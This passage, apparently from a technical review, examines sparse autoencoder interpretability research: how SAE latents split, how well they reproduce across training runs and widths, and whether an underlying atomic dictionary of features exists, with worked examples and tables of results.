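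How easily latents divide also depends on how the SAE was trained. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found that a meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in a standard SAE's decoder directions, but only 42% in a Matryoshka SAE's. Only the SAE's design changed, so the network's features cannot explain the difference. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions still share a lot of structure.

Levinson instead trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, and penalised any latent whose direction the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. The average strength of the correlation between two latents' firing on the same token fell by 7.5%, while reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Descriptions of the latents also helped another language model tell real examples from altered ones slightly better. The mean score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but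 only 51.6% of the matched latents improved.

In one case, a single latent for the word "too" was replaced by separate latents for "excessively" and "also". This separates two meanings of a word, which differs from dividing a latent for Einstein into "German" and "scientist". With the strongest penalty, correlations between latents increased and reconstruction became much worse. Levinson attributes this to the penalty starting to force apart directions that really do share structure.

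### Choosing a width

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and that researchers should try several widths and choose the one that suits their task. Stitching supports this conclusion. Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 added latents for features the smaller SAE had missed, but it also added more specialised versions of latents the smaller SAE already had, so a researcher who wants the missing features has to accept the specialised latents too.

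Their evidence from practical tasks is less decisive. They used single latents to predict properties such as the language of a text or the sentiment of an Amazon review, and the best width varied between datasets. They also used Targeted Probe Perturbation, which tests whether removing latents affects the classifier for only one concept. Wider SAEs generally did worse on this test, though not at every increase in width. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that the test failed several reliability checks and recommended against using it to evaluate SAEs, so the downward trend is weak evidence for preferring narrow SAEs.

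Matryoshka SAEs avoid the choice between general and specialised latents by including both in one dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues report that as these SAEs get wider, their performance on practical tasks often holds steady or improves, while other designs get worse. If so, some of the trade-off that Leask and colleagues found comes from the standard training objective and might disappear with a better one.

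Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and none of the very wide SAEs that Anthropic has trained, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results are compatible with an ideal dictionary that has a higher training loss than a dictionary of combinations, as in the example of the six colours and shapes. In that case, a wider SAE trained with the same objective could end up further from the ideal dictionary.

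## Does retraining find the same latents?

If SAE training finds a single ideal dictionary, runs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same latents. Leask and colleagues found a 94% match between GPT-2 SAEs of the same width, nearly as predicted, but experiments with other SAE designs gave much lower figures.

### Matching the latents of two SAEs

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so latent 5 in one run need not correspond to latent 5 in another. Researchers therefore have to match latents between runs before comparing them, usually by cosine similarity.

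The simplest method pairs each latent with the nearest one in the other SAE, so several latents can share a partner. For example, "labrador" and "poodle" latents in one SAE might both be closest to a single "dog" latent in the other. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

Both methods pair a latent with another even when nothing in the other SAE resembles it, so researchers also set a threshold, usually a cosine of 0.7. This is far above the cosine of about 0.16 expected by chance for the nearest of 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions. But it is a loose standard for calling two latents the same, because their directions can be about 45 degrees apart, with only half of one's squared length lying along the other.

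The choice between the two methods makes little difference in practice, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that they produced almost the same set of matched latents. The choice of which weights to compare may matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues use only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match encoders and decoders separately and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

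### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, but they shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 58% chance of going unmatched in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight. Some latents must therefore be much less reproducible than others.

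Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual latents recur by training 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a latent with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a latent stable if this share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. About half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

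These proportions depend on how the SAE enforces sparsity:

| SAE design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. The JumpReLU SAE explained almost as much variance as the larger TopK setting, but its share of unstable latents was about a third as large. The SAEs were trained on the same network, so much of the instability must come from the SAE's design.

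Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between runs with L1 penalties than with TopK. This helps to explain the 94% that Leask and colleagues reported, which came from narrower SAEs that did not use TopK. But agreement between runs is not evidence that the latents are right, since every run with an L1 penalty might merge "dog" into "labrador" in the same way.

The effect of width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs on Pythia had less in common between training runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable latents rose from 6% to 47% on layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% on layer 4 of GPT-2.

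Training on more data makes latents more consistent, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. After 5 million tokens, 2% of latents had a strict match, compared with 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the fully trained SAE, so good reconstruction does not show that the latents have stabilised. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

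### Which latents change

Unstable latents in GPT-2 fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Many responded to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro" or end in "-el". Stable latents more often responded to a phrase or a grammatical role, such as reflexive pronouns. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of each kind, removing four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower firing rate. Removing the stable ones still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more.

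A latent can have a sensible description and still not reappear when the SAE is retrained. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given its description predicted with 87% accuracy which texts would activate it. But the latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the latents still received accurate descriptions, but very few were stable, which suggests that reproducible latents depend on something the network has learned.

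Matching latents one pair at a time cannot represent a latent in one SAE that corresponds to two in another. Suvorikova and colleagues instead compare whole dictionaries using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. They give each latent a weight proportional to its average squared activation, which they call its energy. The method then distributes this weight among the latents of the other SAE, counting a move between latents with more similar activations as a shorter distance.

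Suppose one SAE has a latent with 10% of the total energy, and another SAE splits it into two latents with 6% and 4%. The transport plan can send 60% of the original latent's weight to the first and 40% to the second. If the two fire on different inputs and otherwise copy the original, their activation similarities to it are $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ and $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. With a threshold of 0.7, only the first would count as a match, although together the two do exactly what the original did.

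Two real latents, from different runs on a very small model trained on children's stories, both respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan assigned 98.75% of the first-run latent's weight to the second-run latent, but this made up only 54.76% of the second-run latent's weight. The second-run latent therefore also corresponds to other latents in the first run.

Suvorikova and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a larger story model, at two widths each. The strongest latents, which together held half of the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the cost, while the weakest, with a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. Latents that contribute little activation therefore account for a disproportionate share of the disagreement, which fits the GPT-2 results. These figures are averages without confidence intervals, and the regularisation makes the cost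 positive even when an SAE is compared with itself.

### Two bases for one plane

Two runs can learn different directions and still describe the same part of activation space. Suppose some activations lie in a plane, and a TopK SAE has two latents for it, both of which may be active at once. The data contains the inputs (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two runs learn these solutions:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
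| Decoder directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) |
| Activations for (3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 2.83 and 1.41 |
| Activations for (5, 1) | 5 and 1 | 4.24 and 2.83 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of all activations | 10 | 11.31 |

The best one-to-one pairing matches (1, 0) with (0.71, −0.71) and (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71). Both matches have a cosine of 0.71, so they just pass a threshold of 0.7 and would fail one of 0.75. But the two runs span the same plane, because we can build any point in it from either run's two directions.

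With more dimensions, the individual latents can differ more. In three dimensions, the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 are perpendicular to one another, and none has a cosine above 0.67 with any of the three axes. In four dimensions, the highest cosine can be as low as 0.5.

Runs A and B have the same TopK loss, since both reconstruct the inputs perfectly with two active latents. An L1 penalty would be lower for run A, because its activations have a smaller sum. This may be one reason L1 training gives more reproducible latents.

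More varied data could also determine which solution is better. To reconstruct the input (0, 2), run B would need activations of 1.41 and −1.41, but ordinary SAEs do not allow negative activations. If the data included this input, run B's solution would be worse than run A's, and an SAE that learned it would have failed to find the better one. Without this input, both solutions are equally good, so the objective has no unique answer.

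### Do unstable latents span the same subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in GPT-2. For each run $a$, they collected the decoder directions of all its unstable latents into a matrix $X_a$ and found the $r$ perpendicular directions that best summarise them. They then measured how much of the unstable latents' squared length in another run $s$ lies in this subspace:

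$$\text{fit}_{a \to s}(r) = \frac{\|P_a(r)\, X_s\|^2}{\|X_s\|^2}$$

$P_a(r)$ keeps only the part of each direction that lies in run $a$'s subspace. For the two runs in the plane example, the fit is 1 at $r = 2$. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the fit from run $a$'s subspace with the fit from run $s$'s own best $r$ directions, and the two were close across many pairs of runs.

This does not show that small neighbourhoods are reproducible. The subspace covers the unstable latents of the whole dictionary and has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 615 to 620 for samples of stable latents of the same size. The unstable latents therefore occupy a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, but that part is still far larger than the neighbourhood of a single concept.

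The comparison with a run's own best fit also shows how high the score could be, but not what score to expect by chance. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of the squared length on average, and even a fit well above that could come from the general shape of the activations. A subspace of the same size fitted to stable latents would be a better baseline.

Gerasimov and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions. It worked nearly as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on, with an F1 score of up to about 0.73. F1 combines the share of unstable latents the classifier finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, and labelling every latent unstable would score below 0.2. Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in a recognisable region from one run to the next.

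They also built a synthetic example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspaces these latents spanned were more similar between runs than random subspaces.

Mixing within the plane is probably only part of the explanation. If a run had even ten latents at random angles in that plane, a given direction would have a match within 45 degrees about 94% of the time. The observed rate is much lower, which suggests that the runs had few latents in the plane or that many of the latents pointed partly out of it. Gerasimov and colleagues describe shared subspaces as one mechanism of instability, which may not account for every unstable latent in a real model.

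To test directly whether neighbourhoods recur across runs, researchers could take an unstable latent and its nearest neighbours and look for a group in another run that spans the same few dimensions. They would need to compare the result with groups of the same size from elsewhere in the dictionary.

### When the directions agree but the activations differ

Even two SAEs with identical decoder directions may use different latents for the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using a dictionary that contains two bases for one plane. If two SAEs each had all four latents from the example above, one encoder could represent (3, 1) with run A's pair and the other with run B's. Both representations would be equally sparse and accurate.

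Reconstruction error does little to determine how an encoder divides activity between close neighbours. If two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.98, raising one activation by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the reconstruction by only 0.2, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular latents.

Nelson and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active on each input. Matched decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.81. But only 40% of the latents active in either SAE were active in both, which means the SAEs shared about 23 of their 40 active latents.

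Sets of active latents can also change in unexpected ways within one SAE. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether the latents active for two features together are the union of those active for each feature alone. In simulations with 50 dimensions and 10 to 100 known features, the overlap between the actual and expected sets was usually between 0.8 and 1. In a larger simulation, the overlap was low when the SAE had far fewer latents than features, but improved sharply as the SAE became wider. With 5,000 features, some SAEs passed the test with fewer than 5,000 latents, so a dictionary can combine features predictably without having a latent for each.

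Real language models did not follow this pattern. When Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone switched off. Feature absorption is unlikely to be the main cause, because a similar share switched off in Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption. In the middle layers of one Gemma model, about 60% of the latents that switched off had been active at an earlier layer.

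This experiment kept the SAE fixed, so it didn't directly test retraining. The language model may also represent "shovel" differently after "yellow", in which case the SAE should use different latents. But the experiment does show that a comparison between two training runs could give different results for the same noun in different phrases.

### Failed training or no unique answer?

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs must converge to the same latents, apart from their order, as the amount of data grows if four conditions hold:

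- The SAEs have the same architecture and objective.
- Their training samples represent the same data.
- Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.
- All solutions with the lowest loss contain the same latents.

Experiments that change only the starting weights satisfy the first two conditions, so any disagreement that remains with enough data must mean that at least one of the others fails. Paulo and Belrose blame the training process. The SAE's loss is not convex, so training can get stuck in one of many local optima. But the measurements so far do not rule out several equally good solutions. Unstable latents also affect reconstruction so little that solutions with different latents could have almost the same loss, even if only one were optimal.

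Gerasimov and colleagues showed that a more reproducible dictionary can be nearly as accurate. They pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. Standard training had not found this dictionary, and the further training made some of its latents less reproducible, so the objective itself may favour directions that vary between runs.

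Nelson and colleagues tried to remove three obstacles to agreement. They allowed negative activations, because ordinary SAEs need separate latents for a direction and its opposite. They also penalised overlap between latents that are likely to be active together, with a penalty proportional to $c^2$ for a pair with cosine $c$. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its activations over five steps.

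They tested these changes on artificial data generated from 4,096 random directions and on Pythia-160M. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it:

| Design | Artificial data: matched cosine | Artificial data: overlap of active sets | Pythia: matched cosine | Pythia: overlap of active sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative activations | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
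| Overlap penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, the final design produced nearly the same dictionary and activations every time, so a solution existed that ordinary TopK training had failed to find. On Pythia, allowing negative activations helped, but the final design was slightly less consistent than ordinary TopK, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error.

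Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining problem on Pythia, though they also suggest that the SAEs may have been too small. Their proof that runs will nearly agree assumes a low reconstruction error and enough variety in which latents are active together and how strongly. The error fell to 0.001 on the artificial data, which had exactly as many features as the SAE had latents, but only to 0.148 on Pythia. Nobody knows how many features Pythia's activations contain or whether they have a unique sparse description.

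## Could one atomic dictionary lie behind the variation?

SAEs that differ in width, sparsity or starting weights learn different latents, but each could still be a partial copy of the same underlying dictionary. Peng and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. They assume that a language model builds its representations from a fixed set of atoms, work out from this what SAEs of different sizes should learn, and test these predictions on two models.

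### The postulate

In their definition, an $(m,k)$-dictionary has $m$ directions of length one, which form the columns of a matrix $B$, and gives each input $x$ a list of activations $u(x)$. The activations are never negative, and at most $k$ of them are above zero. There must also be a fixed number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$\|Bv\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\| \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ non-zero entries}$$

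This last condition ensures that each vector has only one sparse description. If two different lists of $k$ activations produced the same vector, their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $B$ would map it to zero, which the condition forbids.

The postulate is that there is an $(M,K)$-dictionary $A, z$ with

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's representation of the input. The $M$ columns of $A$ are the atoms, and $K$ is the largest number of atoms that any input needs. It must be possible to recover the activations from $f(x)$ by some method, but not necessarily by a linear probe, which is the stricter requirement that Garg and colleagues studied.

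The postulate allows atoms to be neighbours. For two atoms with cosine $c$, it requires $|c| \le 1-\gamma^2$, so a $\gamma$ of 0.5 allows cosines up to 0.75. It excludes the opposite pairs that the 2022 toy models learned, because the two members cancel when equally active. It also excludes a dictionary that contains two atoms and a mixture of them, such as the three latents for "the", mathematical prose and "the" in mathematics. Standard SAE training does not enforce the condition, so a real SAE can learn a dictionary that violates it.

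### When the atoms are unique

The atoms are unique only if the inputs combine them in enough different ways. For any set of $K$ atoms, the activations of each input that uses only those atoms form a point in a $K$-dimensional space. The representation is *K-rich* if, for every such set, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the points. When $K$ is 2, every pair of atoms must occur together in infinitely many ratios of strength.

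Peng and colleagues call an $(m,k)$-dictionary efficient if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It has the same size and description length as the atomic dictionary ($m = M$ and $k = K$).
- It has a shorter description length ($k < K$).
- It has fewer entries and less than twice the description length ($m < M$ and $k < 2K$).

Their uniqueness theorem states that if $z$ is K-rich, the only efficient dictionary that reproduces every $f(x)$ exactly is the atomic one, apart from the order of its entries. For example, if $K$ is 32, an exact dictionary with even one entry fewer than $M$ must use at least 64 entries on some input.

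Comparing two dictionaries with the same $M$ and $K$ shows why the atoms are so hard to replace. Suppose $K$ is 2. The atoms "blue" and "square" span a plane, and their activations occur in so many ratios that a second dictionary needs a pair of directions spanning the whole plane. It also needs a pair spanning the plane of "blue" and "circle". The two planes meet only along the "blue" direction, so the second dictionary must have an entry there too.

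The earlier example of three colours and three shapes is not K-rich, because each colour and shape has a fixed strength and two colours never occur together. It is therefore not a counterexample, even though a dictionary of nine combinations describes every coloured shape with one active entry instead of two. If the strengths varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could no longer reproduce every blue square.

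Real text is not K-rich either. One reason is that a model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many inputs, and finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines. This is fairly harmless because the proof would still work with a large enough finite set. It only needs to rule out as many subspaces as there are ways to choose the rival dictionary's active entries.

Hierarchies are a more serious problem. If "labrador" never occurs without "dog", no input uses a set of atoms that includes "labrador" but not "dog". The theorem therefore does not apply to parent and child features, which give rise to many neighbouring latents. Peng and colleagues also point out that the theorem does not show that atoms exist, and that its conclusion is so strong that one could treat it as evidence against the postulate.

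### The recovery principle

The uniqueness theorem covers only dictionaries that reproduce every input exactly, and trained SAEs do not do this. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle, for dictionaries that have fewer entries than there are atoms and only approximate the activations.

Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of atom $i$, meaning the share of inputs on which it is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. The tail mass is the total prevalence of all the atoms after the first $m$:

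$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

A dictionary with $m$ entries recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs. The stricter we make "nearly", the larger $C$ becomes.

An SAE could learn the $m$ most common atoms, and its average error would then be at most proportional to the tail mass $T(m)$. A well-trained SAE therefore cannot do much worse. An SAE that represented a common atom $i$ badly would have an error roughly proportional to $p_i$, which is too large for a well-trained SAE if $p_i$ is much larger than $T(m)$.

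The proof assumes that exactly $K$ atoms are active on each input and that the SAE can use $K$ latents, though in practice nobody knows $K$. It also assumes that, for any two atoms, each regularly occurs without the other.

The guarantee is weak. If the prevalence of the $i$-th atom is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows with the width $m$ as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. Peng and colleagues use $\alpha = 1.6$ in many of their simulations, which gives $m^{0.375}$. At a width of 131,072, this is about 83 multiplied by an unknown constant. Doubling the width increases the number of atoms covered by only about 30%.

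The constant $C$ could weaken the guarantee much further. In the proof, $C$ is above $10^{19}$ even if only two atoms are active at a time, so at this exponent the theorem, taken literally, does not guarantee even one atom at any width that researchers have trained. Peng and colleagues did not try to minimize the constant, and they acknowledge that the bound is not tight.

SAEs did much better in their simulations. In one set, each input combined 8 of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions. With an exponent of 1.6 and eight active latents, about 94–96% of an SAE's latents had a counterpart with similar activations in every wider SAE. This shows that SAEs can find a stable dictionary when the data has one. But these atoms were random, so they did not include families of neighbours.

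### Do latents persist as SAEs get wider?

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Both are text embedders, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search system can compare texts. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs at nine widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 90 million vectors. They raised the number of active latents from 32 in the narrowest SAEs to 128 in the widest.

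The first prediction is that many latents in a narrow SAE reappear in every wider one. Matches with a cosine of at least 0.7 appeared in all five wider SAEs for 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions at a width of 4,096. The table compares the Gemini results with the number of latents that two runs of the *same* width shared, and with the number the theorem would guarantee if its constant were 1.

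| Width | Guarantee with a constant of 1 | Matched in a second run | Matched in every wider SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 10 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 23 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 49 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

Far more latents persist than the theorem guarantees, which is encouraging for the atomic theory. But the test was easy to pass, since a persistence rate of 5% would also have satisfied the theorem.

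At a width of 32,768, almost as many latents reappear in every wider SAE as in a second run at the same width, so whatever makes training runs differ probably explains most of the missing matches. At 512, about a third of the latents reappear in a second run but not in every wider SAE. These may be mixtures that a very narrow SAE learns reliably and a wider one replaces. The percentages are not fully comparable, because a latent at width 512 needs eight matches and one at 32,768 needs only two.

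A cosine of 0.7 is also too low to separate atoms from mixtures, since an equal mixture of a parent and child would narrowly pass as a match for the parent. Comparing activations helps, and by that measure 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents at width 4,096 persisted. At the same width, with 128 active latents instead of 32, direction persistence fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

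Common latents persisted more often, as the recovery principle predicts. For SAEs with 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. But common features have more training examples, so an SAE might learn them more consistently even if the network had no fixed set of atoms.

Wider SAEs also kept about as many common latents as narrower ones and added rarer ones. If SAEs only divided the data more finely, the common latents should have disappeared, as large clusters do when a standard clustering algorithm produces more clusters. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on width and sparsity force part of this pattern, because when the number of active latents is limited, the latents in a wider SAE must be less prevalent on average.

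### Do different training texts give the same latents?

The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of text, including one based on Wikipedia and one without it. Pairs of SAEs shared 26–59% of their directions. Pairs of dictionaries made from principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most, shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

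Principal components are a weak baseline. When the data varies about equally along several directions, a small change in the data can rotate the components without changing the space they span. Eight of the ten pairs of text mixtures also shared at least one dataset. A stronger comparison would use another method that learns a large set of non-perpendicular directions.

Some latents appear in both models. The models' vectors have different dimensions, so Peng and colleagues compared activations on the same texts. Between the two widest SAEs, they found about 11,000 matching pairs of latents whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. These pairs include about 8% of each dictionary. One pair responds to mechanical bearings, and another to trade tariffs. This suggests that some features depend on the text or on what both models have to represent, though shared training data could have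 the same effect.

### Do lost parent features come back?

The third prediction conflicts most clearly with the usual account of feature splitting. If atoms exist, a general feature that disappears as an SAE gets wider should return once the SAE is wide enough to have latents for both the parent and its children.

Peng and colleagues extended their recovery theorem to families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. They then looked for latents that matched known categories at several levels: first letters and two-letter prefixes, continents and countries, and biological groups from kingdom to genus. For each category, they chose the best latent on one part of the data and tested it on the rest. On average, both general and specific categories scored best at widths of 65,536 or 131,072.

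Words that start with "a" show the predicted loss and return. The table gives the share of words with each prefix that activate the general "a" latent in the Gemini SAEs.

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of the words that the general latent misses. At 131,072, the SAE has latents for these prefixes as well as a general latent that covers nearly all the words.

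However, the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the narrower SAEs 128 active latents. The general latent seems to have split because too few latents could be active at once, rather than because the SAE had too few in total. This supports the idea that parent and child latents can coexist, but weakens the claim that increasing the SAE's width brings the parent back.

Dorrell's theorem shows that an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty cannot keep separate latents for a parent feature and a child feature that never occurs without the parent. In the widest Gemini SAE, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent was usually active whenever a more specific one was. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. The two results are compatible because a TopK SAE limits how many latents are active without penalising their total activation.

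### Clusters as molecules

Peng and colleagues explain clusters of neighbouring latents by distinguishing atoms from molecules, which are learned directions that combine several atoms. Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with one latent for this family learns mostly "pet", with a little of each animal. An SAE with two latents merges "pet" into each animal, as in the earlier example of dog breeds. An SAE with three latents can learn the atoms themselves if enough latents are active at once.

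On this account, the latents near Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent are close to it because they share an atom for the area. Some respond to Alcatraz and the Presidio, and a narrower SAE had a broader San Francisco latent. Peng and colleagues infer that the sparsity penalty in Anthropic's SAEs was too strong. They predict that similarity between related latents should fall substantially in SAEs with enough latents and enough of them active.

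They tested this on the Gemini latents that best matched "a" and the two-letter prefixes beginning with it. Each SAE had 22 distinct latents for these categories, which form 231 pairs. The median cosine was 0.144 at a width of 32,768 and 0.008 at 131,072. Two random directions in the same 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine about 0.018 away from 0, so a typical pair in the wider SAE was no closer than chance.

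This is only one family in one model, and the prefixes have unusually clear boundaries. The wider SAE also had 128 active latents instead of 64, trained for twice as many steps and had a stronger auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Increasing the number of active latents was enough to remove the dip in the "a" latent, so it may also explain much of the fall in cosine.

Peng and colleagues broke molecules into atoms by using the latents of the widest Gemini SAE as stand-ins for the atoms. In the 2,048-wide SAE, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each included an "a" component of about 0.35. This shared component would add only about 0.12 to the cosine between any two of them, so these latents form a much looser cluster than equal mixtures would.

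They also analysed a latent in the 4,096-wide SAE that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. A combination of 17 latents from the widest SAE reproduced 95% of that latent's squared length. The best 17 random directions would reproduce only about 13%, so the widest SAE has directions that help to describe the narrower one.

This does not show that the widest SAE has reached the atoms. Each of its latents counts as a single atom because the analysis uses those latents as its basic units. As with a meta-SAE, the parts we find depend on the dictionary we use to look for them. A wider SAE with more active latents could divide the stand-ins again. If it instead contained most of them unchanged, that would be much better evidence for the theory.

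### Why sibling cosines are not fixed

Even if an SAE recovers every feature in a family, the cosines between its latents may not tell us how the network arranges those features. Let $p$ be the direction of a parent and $c$ that of a child, with activations $z_p$ and $z_c$. Peng and colleagues point out that, for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_p\, p + z_c\, c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\, p + z_c\,(c - \lambda p)$$

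The left side is the original description. On the right, the child has the new direction $c - \lambda p$ and the parent has a larger activation to compensate. The child never occurs without the parent, so both latents are active on exactly the same inputs as before. The reconstruction and the number of active latents also stay the same.

Suppose the parent has two children, and $p$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are perpendicular and have length one. In the new description, the children point along $c_1 - \lambda p$ and $c_2 - \lambda p$. Their dot product is

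$$(c_1 - \lambda p)\cdot(c_2 - \lambda p) = \lambda^2$$

because every other term is zero. Each direction has length $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, so the cosine between the siblings is

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2}$$

The cosine between each child and the parent is $-\lambda/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$.

| $\lambda$ | Cosine between siblings | Cosine between parent and child |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.38 |
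| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.71 |

The same family can therefore look perpendicular or tightly clustered without any change in when its latents fire. The condition on $\gamma$ limits $\lambda$, because the parent and child directions become nearly opposite as $\lambda$ grows, but it still allows a wide range of sibling cosines. For one parent with two children and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, the sibling cosine can be anything from 0 to 0.45.

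Chanin and colleagues studied the same identity as a source of absorption. Absorption corresponds to a negative $\lambda$, which lowers the L1 penalty, while a positive $\lambda$ raises the total activation and so the penalty. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so its objective does not determine the sibling cosine. The theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees when latents fire but not their directions.

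This makes the prefix test harder to interpret. A median sibling cosine of 0.144 could come from molecules that contain some of the parent, or from fully recovered features with a $\lambda$ of 0.41. The cosine with the parent would help tell them apart, since it would be positive for the molecules and negative for the recovered features. We should also check whether the parent latent fires across the whole family. The fall to 0.008 does not follow from the theory alone, because nothing in the theory implies that training would lead to a $\lambda$ close to zero.

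For families like these, then, the theory supports a weaker ideal dictionary than the name suggests. It could have a definite list of features and definite rules for when each is active, but no single correct angle between two sibling features.

### Smith's objection

The postulate requires atoms to account for the whole representation. In the post *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) argues that the success of SAEs does not justify such a strong claim. Smith distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong version, in which they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong version much more speculative.

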